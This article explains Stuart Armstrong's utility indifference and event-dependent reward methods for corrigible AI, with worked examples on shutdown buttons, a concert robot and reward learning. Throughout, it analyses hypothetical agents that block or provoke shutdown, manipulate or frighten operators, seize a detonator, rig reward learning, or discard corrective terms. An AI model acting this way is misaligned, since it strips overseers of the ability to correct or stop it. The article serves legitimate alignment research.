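# Stuart Armstrong's event-dependent rewards and utility indifference

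## What is utility indifference, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Utility indifference is a technique from AI safety theory for building an agent that gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. A designer starts with the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, and adjusts the numbers so that the agent expects the same value whether or not the event happens. The philosopher and mathematician Stuart Armstrong introduced it in *Utility indifference* (2010), a short technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mainly to address the possibility of humans destroying or switching off the agent. His later work on event-dependent rewards, where an agent's reward depends on whether something like a button press happens, grew out of that report.

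### Why a reward-maximising agent interferes

An agent that always picks the action with the most expected paperclips will favor actions that keep people away from its off switch, if it can predict that being off means fewer paperclips. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, stresses that this follows from the paperclip goal alone, without any survival drive.

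Events that change an agent's goal cause the same problem as events that stop the agent. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. It knows that if it asks its programmers which value is right, they will answer "cake". It doesn't ask, because asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while keeping its mixed values lets it produce three deaths, worth 1.5 at half weight.

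*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote with three researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against trying to patch this with penalties for deception, blocking the switch and so on. A penalised agent still benefits from changing its programmers' minds, so it has reason to search for ways of doing so that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and his colleagues would prefer a system that never runs this search.

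### The shutdown problem in three steps

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to three steps. The agent takes an action, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The designer has one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S, and has to combine them. The obvious way is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

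The difficulty is deciding how much reward the agent should get for shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press it. The agent could give up 1 unit of value either to obstruct the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or to provoke the programmers, which raises it to 90%. Its expected value under each option is as follows.

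| First action | Shutdown pays 0 | Shutdown pays 10 | Shutdown pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Obstruct the button | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

With a shutdown payoff of 0, the agent obstructs the button, since a 90% chance of 9 beats a 50% chance of 10. With a payoff of 20, it provokes a press. Normal work is the best option only when the shutdown payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range shrinks as interfering loses less utility. If the loss is 0.1 instead of 1, the range is about 9.78 to 10.03. Soares and colleagues prove that for any action that loses some utility but makes a press less likely, a low enough shutdown payoff makes the action worthwhile, and that for any such action that makes a press more likely, a high enough payoff does. The second failure may be worse, because an agent that cannot reach its own button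 could deliberately do harm so that people press it.

In the example, a payoff of exactly 10 works because it matches what the agent could get with the button unpressed. But the payoff has to change when the agent's expectations do. If the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of normal operation to 50, a payoff of 10 is far too low, and the agent has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. If the value of normal operation instead falls to 2, the agent prefers shutdown.

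Soares and colleagues list five requirements for the combined utility function:

1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must give the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It must give the agent no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. It must favour building subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
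5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

They chose shutdown as a simple case of corrigibility, which means that an agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, correction by the people responsible for it. They knew of no design that met all five requirements. Researchers are still proposing solutions. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they have no preference about how long they run.

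### Armstrong's 2010 construction

Armstrong's proposal predates this list by five years. Arbital credits it as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, but judges that it did not succeed. In Armstrong's scenario, a person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint that it has turned on humanity. An AI that foresees this will take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. But if the AI expected as much value from being blown up as from defecting successfully, these preparations would gain it nothing, and each extra step would add a chance of failure. If it defected at all, it would most likely do so while the person still controlled the detonator.

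To set the two utilities equal by hand, the designer would have to know what successful defection is worth to the AI, and a designer who knew that would simply make it worthless. Armstrong instead makes the explosion depend on a random event X, which comes out as 1 or 0. In his 2015 paper's illustration, pressing the button sends a signal down a wire, where a random event nearly always lets the signal through but can block it. The agent's utility function needs to define only this event.

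The adjustment goes as follows. Take all the possible worlds in which X takes place, and put two worlds in the same group whenever their histories are identical up to X. Each group E then splits into E1, the worlds where X = 1, and E0, the worlds where X = 0. Write U(E1) and U(E0) for the average of the original utility u over each part, weighted by probability. The new utility v equals u in every world where X = 0, and in every world where X never takes place. Where X = 1, it is

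v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose that in one group of worlds, the AI has defected and left the detonator alone. Under u, half of the group's detonation worlds are worth −5 and half are worth 5, so they average 0, while the worlds where the signal fails average 40. Adding 40 to each detonation world raises the values to 35 and 45. This preserves their order but brings their average to 40, matching the worlds where the signal fails. If p is the probability that X = 1, the group's expected value is 40p + 40(1 − p) = 40, whatever p is.

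If the original agent leaves the detonator alone, its expected value is 40(1 − p), where p is the probability that the explosives work. When p is 99%, that value is 0.4, so the agent would seize the detonator first if doing so left it with 39. The adjusted agent values leaving the detonator alone at 40, so it doesn't seize it for 39.

Each history needs its own correction, because a single correction for all the detonation worlds can fail when the agent learns something new. An exchange in the comments under Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* shows how. In its example, an AI is equally likely to have a backup copy or not, and it values every outcome at 2 except being destroyed without a backup, which it values at 0. Detonation worlds average 1 and the others 2, so adding 1 to each detonation world makes the AI indifferent. If it then learns that it has no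 backup, destruction is worth 1 to it and survival 2, so it has a reason to interfere again. Grouping worlds by history avoids this by adding 2 when there is no backup and 0 when there is one. Nothing the agent can observe before X separates the worlds within a group, so new evidence either rules out the whole group or leaves its balance unchanged.

Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement for X for two reasons. First, its probability stays fixed, whereas a clever agent might learn to predict an ordinary coin toss or a stock price. Second, if the agent became certain before X that X = 0 could not happen, U(E0) would be an average over impossible worlds, which requires dividing zero by zero, and an implementation might then do anything. He allowed that a coin tossed in a chaotic environment might also work.

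This approach is appealing because the correction uses only two averages, so nobody has to understand u or know what the agent values and why. A commenter on the forum post objected that if you know the utility function you don't need to filter it, and if you don't know it you can't. The reply was that having access to a utility function is very different from foreseeing which outcomes it will lead to, and the filter needs only the access. This seems right as far as it goes, but someone still has to sort possible worlds into the required groups. Armstrong conceded that humans would probably be unable to do this, that the AI would be much better at it, and that delegating it to the AI is potentially dangerous. As partial reassurance, he proved that the balance also holds for coarser groupings, so people with a cruder version of the utility function could check it at whatever level of detail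 they can manage.

Why not just make the agent believe that the button will never work? According to Armstrong, "the button would never be pushed" is a hard concept to define, and planting false beliefs in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. Adjusting the values produces much the same behaviour and leaves the beliefs accurate. The adjusted agent acts as if the signal will always fail, while knowing perfectly well that it almost never does. (A later objection, "managing the news", applies to a variant that Soares and colleagues examined, which balances a pressed button against an unpressed one: that agent can profit by arranging for bad outcomes to trigger the button. Armstrong's 2010 agent gains nothing by this, because his correction matches worlds with the same history up to X, and by then the bad outcome has already happened in all of them.)

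The explosives example is weaker than the mathematics. Another commenter pointed out that the observer could also cut the power or call for help, and the AI is not indifferent to those actions. It would probably keep appearing cooperative until it could defeat every other countermeasure. Armstrong more or less agreed that the example wasn't ideal, and suggested using the method to make an AI that only answers questions indifferent to the effects of its answers, by sending them through a channel with a tiny chance of erasing them.

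### From utilities to rewards

In 2015 Armstrong extended the method from shutdown to changes of goal, adding a compensating term that cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose by switching. Two forum posts then tried to organize the growing number of proposals. *All the indifference designs* collected the known variants, and Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, suggested interpreting all of them as rewards equal to a difference between two expected values. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, cover the methods more fully. Armstrong released the first version of that paper in December 2017, and the final version, from June 2018, has Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University as co-author.

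This paper replaces utilities over whole worlds with rewards for what an agent sees and does. A **world model** describes, over a fixed number of turns n, the possible states of the world, the observations and actions open to the agent, and the probabilities linking them, but it doesn't include rewards. A **history** is the sequence of observations and actions so far, o₀a₀o₁a₁…oₜ, and a full history runs to turn n. A **reward function** assigns a number to each full history, and a **policy** specifies how the agent acts after any partial history.

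An event X enters through its **indicator variable** I_X, which gives each full history a number from 0 to 1: the probability that X happened in that history. A value strictly between 0 and 1 means that the agent's record of the episode does not settle the question. Partway through, the agent can only have an expectation of I_X, and this may depend on the policy π it follows from there. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the event **unriggable** if the policy makes no difference, that is, if

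I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h)

for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′. Otherwise the event is **riggable**. A coin that somebody else tosses is unriggable. The agent's expectation of heads moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1 when it sees the coin, but nothing it does beforehand shifts the odds. The shutdown button in the table above is riggable, because the chance of a press runs from 10% to 90% depending on the first action.

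Armstrong and O'Rourke had three goals. The first is event-dependent rewards, where the agent's reward depends on certain events without giving it a motive to manipulate their probability. The paper offers three constructions for this. The second is effective disbelief, where the agent behaves as if some event could never happen, much as the AI in Armstrong's 2010 paper does with its explosives. The third is seamless transition, where the agent pursues one reward until a given moment and another afterwards, and is indifferent to the change beforehand.

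Armstrong and O'Rourke also claim that the indifference would persist in an agent much more capable than its controllers, so the methods could help control agents of any power. The argument for this is decent. A clever enough agent can get round locks and tripwires, but being cleverer doesn't help it gain from an event when there is nothing to gain. However, the result assumes that the agent knows the true world model. If the agent's own estimate differs, Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the whole construction has to use that estimate instead. For an agent that far outstrips its controllers, the safeguard would then depend on probabilities that the controllers can read off from the agent but may be unable to check.

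## How can a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence it?

Armstrong and O'Rourke compare their three constructions using a robot that works at a concert. It hands out wristbands that show who is old enough to drink, and later it sells drinks. Half of the attendees are of age. The robot first sees whether someone looks of age, which is accurate two-thirds of the time. It then gives the person a wristband, withholds one, or asks for ID, which shows for certain whether they are of age. There is then a 1% chance that a human checks the person's ID and corrects any mistake by adding or removing a wristband. Finally, the robot sees whether the person has a wristband and decides whether to sell them a drink.

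The robot's reward has two parts. For wristbands, it loses 1 if a human catches a wrong decision, and it also loses 1 if it asks for ID. For drinks, it earns 1 by selling to someone with a wristband and loses 1 by selling to someone without one.

If the designer adds these two parts together, the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband. Its expected reward is 99/100 per attendee, because it loses a sale and incurs the penalty only for the 1 in 200 who are under age and get caught. If it gives wristbands only to people who look of age, its expected reward is 149/300, about half as much, because it turns away half of its customers.

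The wristband determines whether a sale earns anything, and the robot decides who gets one, so "this person has a wristband" is a riggable event.

### Compound rewards

The simplest construction is the compound reward. The designer picks several events, at most one of which can happen, and multiplies each event's indicator variable by its own reward function:

R = I_X₁R₁ + I_X₂R₂ + … + I_XₖRₖ.

With a single event X, the reward is I_X R₁ + (1 − I_X)R₀, so R₁ applies if X happens and R₀ applies if it doesn't. If the agent never learns for certain whether X happened, it weights each reward by the probability that it applies.

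Every event in the sum has to be unriggable. Suppose somebody else tosses a coin to decide whether a factory robot should make cups or plates, and cups earn more. The robot would do better if the coin came up "cups", but before the toss it can only prepare for both outcomes, and afterwards it makes whichever product the coin selected. The concert robot's drinks reward has the same form but fails because its event is riggable.

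This requirement excludes the most useful case. As the first draft of the paper acknowledges, a good reason to want an event-dependent reward is to let people step in and change what the agent is doing. People should base that decision on the agent's behaviour, and a button they press in response to that behaviour is riggable. The other two constructions try to avoid this problem by substituting unriggable events for the riggable one.

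### The policy counterfactual

The policy counterfactual makes the reward depend on whether X would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy π₀. Calculating this takes two steps. For each state s in which the world could have started, the world model gives the probability that X happens if the agent follows π₀ from there. Call this I_X(π₀, s). The agent then averages over the possible starting states, using what it has learned from its history h:

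I_Y(h) = Σₛ μ(s | h) I_X(π₀, s),

where μ(s | h) is the probability that the world started in state s, given h. The reward is I_Y R₁ + (1 − I_Y)R₀.

The new event Y is unriggable even if X isn't, because the world's starting state was fixed before the agent did anything. The agent can learn what that state was but can't change it, and it can't expect genuine evidence to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses.

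The concert robot's default policy is to ask everyone for ID. Under that policy, people would get a wristband exactly when they are of age, so I_Y is the robot's probability P that the person is of age. Selling a drink is then worth P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1, so the robot sells only if P is above 1/2. For someone who looks under age, P is 1/3. Giving this person a wristband doesn't change whether they are of age, so it doesn't increase the reward from selling them a drink, and it risks a penalty.

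The method needs a default policy under which X would give a sensible answer. It also needs a world model that is right about what would have happened under that policy, which is harder than predicting what the agent will see. Suppose a coin toss decides X. One model could treat the result as already fixed in the starting state, and another as random at the moment of the toss. Both give heads a probability of one half. But an agent that sees heads can infer under the first model that the coin would also have landed heads under the default policy, while under the second it can't infer how the coin would have landed.

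The main drawback of the policy counterfactual is that the agent obeys a hypothetical choice instead of the one its operators actually make. Suppose a steward takes a wristband away from an adult who has drunk too much. If the robot knows that this person is of age, it keeps selling to them, because an ID check would have earned them a wristband. The problem is worse with a shutdown button. Suppose the agent's default policy is the obvious one of doing nothing. If people press the button because the agent has done something alarming, the press has no effect on its goal, because they wouldn't have pressed it had the agent done nothing. The policy counterfactual is therefore a reasonable way to learn what people would have wanted, but a poor way to give them control.

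### The causal counterfactual

The causal counterfactual keeps the operators' actual choice. It uses two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀. If Y₁ happens, X is certain to happen whatever the agent does, and if Y₀ happens, X is certain not to. The reward is

R = I_Y₀R₀ + I_Y₁R₁,

so the agent earns nothing if neither of them happens. The final version of the paper also requires each event to be independent of the reward that it multiplies.

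The agent can't change the probability of Y₀ or Y₁, so it gains nothing by influencing X. But X still affects its behaviour. Once the agent sees that X has happened, it can rule out Y₀ but not Y₁, so it maximises R₁, the only reward it can still receive. If it sees that X has not happened, it maximises R₀ for the same reason.

At the concert, the two events are outcomes of the human checks. Y₀ is "a human checked this person, who is of age", which guarantees a wristband, and Y₁ is "a human checked this person, who is under age", which guarantees no wristband. X is therefore the event of having no wristband. The robot now earns 1 for selling a drink if Y₀ happened, loses 1 if Y₁ happened, and gets 0 otherwise. A wristband rules out Y₁, so the robot can only gain by selling to someone who has one, while the lack of a wristband rules out Y₀, so it can only lose by selling to anyone else.

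For someone who looks under age, the chance that a human checks them and finds them of age is 1/300, and the chance that a human checks them and finds them under age is 2/300. Whatever the robot did earlier, people found to be of age end up with a wristband and people found to be under age end up without one. Drink sales are therefore worth exactly 1/300 whether or not the robot gives out the wristband. Only the expected penalty differs, at 2/300 for giving the wristband and 1/300 for withholding it.

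Armstrong and O'Rourke reach the same conclusion by treating the sale of a drink as independent of Y₀. That assumption isn't quite justified, because the robot looks for a wristband before deciding whether to sell, and a wristband is evidence about Y₀. The direct calculation doesn't need the assumption.

The table shows this person's expected income from drinks minus the expected penalty under each design, calculated from the paper's model.

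| Reward | Give a wristband | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sum | 298/300 − 2/300 = 296/300 | 1/300 − 1/300 = 0 |
| Policy counterfactual | 0 − 2/300 = −2/300 | 1/300 − 1/300 = 0 |
| Causal counterfactual | 1/300 − 2/300 = −1/300 | 1/300 − 1/300 = 0 |

Only the naive robot gives this person a wristband. For someone who looks old enough to drink, giving one is the better choice under all three designs: 298/300 against 0 for the naive sum, 100/300 against 98/300 for the policy counterfactual, and 1/300 against 0 for the causal counterfactual. Asking for ID is never worthwhile, since it lowers the reward by 1 and a drink adds at most 1.

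The causal counterfactual also makes drinks count only when a human checks, so they weigh about a hundred times less against the penalties than before. The designer can restore the balance by multiplying the drinks reward by 100. This doesn't bring back the bad incentive, because the drinks reward is still the same whether the robot gives or withholds the wristband.

### Random events that press the button

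A shutdown button usually has no equivalent of the random ID check, so the designer has to add one. Early drafts of the paper suggest rare quantum events that either press the button or block it. The forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* works through the same idea with a three-sided die. On one side, which comes up very rarely, a hidden mechanism blocks the button (Y₀). On another, equally rare, a mechanism presses it (Y₁). Otherwise people press the button or leave it alone as they like. The agent sees the button but never the die. (The drafts' prose swaps the two events when it explains what the agent learns from a press, but their formal definition gives the version here.)

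In the earlier example, the agent's normal work is worth 10, and it can give up 1 unit of that value to obstruct the button or provoke a press. Suppose each mechanism has a 0.1% chance of activating, and shutting down is worth S. Working normally is then worth 0.001 × 10 + 0.001 × S. Obstructing and provoking are each worth 0.001 × 9 + 0.001 × S, because neither has any effect when a mechanism controls the button. Normal work is therefore better by 0.001 whatever S is, even at the values of 0 and 20 that caused trouble before. When somebody presses the button, the agent can rule out Y₀ and maximises the reward for shutting down. Nearly every press is a human decision, so people have real control.

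The drawback is that the agent plans for worlds that hardly ever occur. Before it learns the state of the button, it has reason to gather resources and put off important decisions, since it will soon know which goal to pursue. More worryingly, it also prepares for failed presses. Its reward for normal work counts only if the mechanism blocks the button, and in some of those worlds people will have tried to press it and found that it doesn't work. They may then try to stop the agent in another way, such as with bombs, the example in the forum post. The agent therefore has reason to prevent this in advance, for instance by psychologically manipulating people.

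This happens because the designer wants the agent to value normal work as it would go if nobody chose to press the button, but the causal counterfactual makes the agent value normal work as it would go if pressing were impossible. People whose press has just failed behave very differently from people who never wanted to press. The designer could tell everyone not to react to a failed press, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic, which seems right. The concert robot avoids the problem because its rare event is an ordinary ID check, after which nobody has any reason to behave unusually. The method is safer when the designer can use an event like that instead of making the button malfunction.

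### Learning a reward function

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) applies these ideas to an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The paper shows that an agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process.

In their example, an agent is about to play chess. If a coin comes up heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward if white wins. If it comes up tails, the agent plays black and gets a reward if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for failing to win as white or for losing as black. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses on purpose. A compound reward built on the event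 "the agent gets the reward for a white win" would meet the 2018 paper's requirement and still have this flaw.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. They illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1, and adopts whichever answer the parent gives.

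- If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either of them reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the world settles which career is right, because that depends on whom the child asks.
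- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

In the riggable case, the child will accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from asking the father, even though asking the father would have been better under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss in this way. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent accept one.

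They also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. However, the matching process may use odd reward functions. When both parents would say "banker", for example, the reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The best policy is also the same for both processes, so this equivalence doesn't stop the chess agent from throwing the game.

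Later authors use these words differently. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a reward uninfluenceable if every policy leads to the same distribution of reward changes as doing nothing. The chess agent seems to pass that test, because swapping leaves the probability of each reward at 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues remove the agent's influence altogether by using a version of the policy counterfactual. They compare three instructions to a new agent. If it has to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that reward. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. If it has to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, writing its own message doesn't change the reward.

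They tested this in a small gridworld, where an agent could walk to the mother, the father, some money (a reward of 10 for a banker) or a stethoscope (a reward of 1 for a doctor). Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent gave each career a weight of one half until it asked a parent, then adopted the first answer it received. The counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would give, which the experimenters also treated as the correct one. The table shows the best policies the agents learned.

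| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

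The second row is the most worrying. The agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but as long as it doesn't ask, half of its reward still comes from the banker's goal. So it avoids the question. In the first row it makes the opposite mistake. It walks over to ask the mother a question whose answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer changes its reward.

These environments are tiny and have known probabilities, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often such behaviour would arise elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the fix requires designers to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That is a serious limitation, since people want to be able to correct an agent mainly because they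 expect to have missed something.

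## When do incentives to manipulate or to bet badly return?

In the three-step shutdown model, a fixed payoff for shutting down stops working as soon as the value of normal work changes. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a version of utility indifference that recalculates the payoff for each first action. The agent still gets the normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets the shutdown utility U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a₁:

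f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The correction, f, adds the utility the agent could have expected with the button unpressed and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent has already taken a₁ when it sees a press, so no later choice can change f. It then maximises U_S, which means shutting down.

If somebody presses the button, the agent's expected value is E[U_S | press] + f(a₁), which equals E[U_N | no press], its expected value if nobody does. In the earlier example, normal work is now worth 10 and interfering with the button is worth 9, whether the reward for shutting down is 0, 10 or 20. The agent won't give up any value to change the chance of a press.

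E[U_N | no press] leaves out what happens under U_N in every world where somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button, even though the agent's own beliefs are still accurate.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch, which is worth 5, or build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm.

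The arm makes tails coincide with a button press without affecting the coin, and the agent's calculation leaves out cases where the button is pressed. The same reasoning applies to long odds. An agent could buy a lottery ticket, build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, and value the plan as if the ticket were sure to win. Instead of building a device, it could commit itself to provoking people into pressing the button after every disappointment. Conversely, if people tend to press the button after something the agent regards as very good news, the agent has a reason to change those people.

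Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, but leave the details to later work.

One way of doing this replaces conditioning with intervention. Conditioning on "no press" picks out the worlds where no press happens, and with the arm in place those are all worlds where the coin landed heads. Intervening means imagining that the button is held up however the coin lands. After a press, the agent gets U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)], where "do" marks an intervention. Without a press, it gets U_N + E[U_S | do(press)]. Assume that shutting down is worth the same whichever way the coin lands, so its value adds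 equally to every option and can be ignored. Heads then gives the agent 10. Tails triggers the arm, and the agent gets 5, the average value of the toss with the button held up. The arm is therefore worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, which is still more than watching is worth.

Intervention limits the damage. If no outcome is worth less than 0, a device like this can at most double the value of a gamble, because the agent swaps a bad result for the average rather than the best case. A ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000,000 is worth 1 on its own. With the device, the conditioning agent values it at 1,000,000 and the intervening agent values it at just under 2.

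The incentive disappears if the designer calculates the compensation from what has happened by the time of the press. If the coin has landed tails, carrying on would be worth 0, so the agent gets 0 after a press. The arm is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and the agent won't build it if doing so reduces its reward. The figures of 7.5 and 5 follow from the two formulas and do not come from the 2015 paper. Armstrong's 2010 construction relies on the same idea, since it compares only worlds that share a history.

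This repair works only if the bad news enters the history before the calculation is made. In the three-step model, the coin and the button arrive in a single observation, so a correction that depends only on the first action comes too early. The calculation must also include everything relevant that the agent knows. If it leaves out a loss that the agent has noticed, the agent again gains more from a press than from carrying on.

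### Corrective rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the history-based calculation for a seamless transition from a reward R to a different reward R′ at time t. Until then, the agent should plan as if it would maximise R forever. At the change, it receives a one-off corrective reward

C = V\*(R) − V(R′).

V\*(R) is the most the agent could expect from continuing with R, given its history so far, and V(R′) is what it actually expects from R′. Before the change, it expects V(R′) + C in total, which equals V\*(R), so its best plan is the best plan for R. After the change, it has already received C, so only R′ affects its choices.

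Suppose the concert robot's reward depends only on wristband penalties at the door, then switches to drink sales at the bar. If the robot gives a wristband to someone who looks under age, it will probably sell them a drink later. But C subtracts the value of that sale, so only the expected penalties matter, which are 2/300 for giving the wristband and 1/300 for withholding it. The robot therefore withholds it, and at the bar it still sells drinks to people who have wristbands.

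Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this arrangement isn't stable. An agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so it has no reason to keep the correction. They suggest subtracting slightly less, so that C = V\*(R) − (1 − ε)V(R′) for some small ε. The agent's total before the change is then V\*(R) + εV(R′), which gives it a small incentive to do well afterwards.

With a button, that stake brings back a small incentive to manipulate. Suppose shutting down is worth 20, ε is 0.01, and the agent can provoke people so that the chance of a press rises from 50% to 90%. Each press is worth an extra 0.2 to the agent, so provoking people raises its expected utility by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. It will do this if interfering loses it 0.05 in utility, but not if it loses 1. The remedy is safe only when the utility lost by manipulating is large compared with ε.

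A change of policy can require the same kind of compensatory reward even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose people sometimes override a robot while it is learning by trial and error. Armstrong and O'Rourke, building on work by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau on interruptible agents, compare two standard learning algorithms. Both estimate the long-run value, Q, of each action in each state and update that estimate after every step using the value of the next state.

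- Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there. It makes no difference to the update whether the robot takes that action or a person forces another one, so the correction is zero.
- Sarsa values the next state by the action that the robot actually takes there. If people keep forcing poor actions in some place, Sarsa learns that going there is bad, and the robot may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it.

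The correction for Sarsa is αγ[Q(chosen action) − Q(forced action)], where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future rewards. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the chosen and forced actions have Q-values of 10 and 2, an interruption lowers the update by 0.5 × 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 3.6. The correction adds 3.6 back, so the robot learns as though nobody had interrupted it.

### Is the switching problem solved?

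In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong's 2015 co-authors worked, argued that fixes of this kind keep failing. The argument is in the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Raemon (2025) reposted it on the forum LessWrong as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. It is written as a conversation with a computer scientist who wants a button that switches an AI from one utility function, U₁, to another, U₂.

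The computer scientist first proposes letting the button decide which utility function applies, and then rescaling the two functions so that the AI expects the same score from both. These proposals fail for the same reasons as a fixed shutdown payoff. The third proposal appears only as "some other clever idea". MIRI replies that it amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button, so after a setback the AI terrifies its user into pressing it.

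A commenter under the post answered with an example. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will get £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device measures how far he is from each place and adjusts his pay to keep his expected reward the same. If he is then 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

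Bob has no reason to press the button or to stop Alice from pressing it. He won't take a route even one minute longer to pass near both places, because the device would compensate him for any delay. This requires no special foresight, since Bob's contract could list the payment for every time and place in advance, or an actuary could calculate it afterwards. The commenter says this fully solves the narrow problem of switching an AI's goals without giving it a reason to control the button. The commenter also acknowledges that the solution closely resembles Armstrong's idea with a known fix for managing the news.

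The commenter is right about the narrow problem, provided that pressing the button matters to Bob only because it changes his destination. MIRI's third reply describes the 2015 agent accurately, as the coin toss shows, but it doesn't describe Bob. If he gets stuck in traffic 50 minutes from the bridge and frightens Alice into pressing the button, the device rewards him as someone 50 minutes from the bridge, so he gains nothing. Koen Holtman, who works on AI policy, similarly says that the 2015 attempt demonstrably manages the news, whereas Armstrong's 2017 design is correct.

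MIRI also wanted an AI that would preserve the code that does the switching and build the same button into any AI it created. Bob would lose nothing by throwing his receiver into the Thames, just as an agent loses nothing by deleting C. So the example doesn't meet MIRI's full specification, though it does answer MIRI's claim that the next clever idea will fail in the same way. MIRI also reports that its workshops, whose participants included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, never produced a really good idea. That is weak evidence that none exists, and MIRI says the problem has had far less attention than string theory.

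### Disbelief and bad bets

An agent with no reason to influence an event may still bet badly on it. Sometimes a designer wants an agent to ignore a possibility, and Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to arrange this without giving it a false belief. Let Z be an unriggable event with indicator variable I_Z. An agent that maximises R while treating Z as impossible behaves exactly like an agent with accurate beliefs and the reward

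R′ = I_Z c + (1 − I_Z)R,

where c is any constant. To see why, split the expected value of R′ into two parts. Where Z happens, the agent gets c whatever it does, and it can't change how often that is. Where Z doesn't happen, it gets R. So its policy makes a difference only in the worlds without Z, and those are the only worlds that a disbeliever considers. If Z were riggable, the agent could make Z more or less common depending on whether c was a good payoff, and the two agents could behave differently.

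For the concert robot, let Z be "no human checks this person's ID". The robot then acts as if a check were certain. If it gives a wristband to someone who looks under age, it has a 1/3 chance of selling a drink and a 2/3 chance of a penalty, for an expected reward of −1/3. The robot therefore withholds the wristband, which has an expected reward of 0 because a later drink sale offsets the penalty for turning away an adult.

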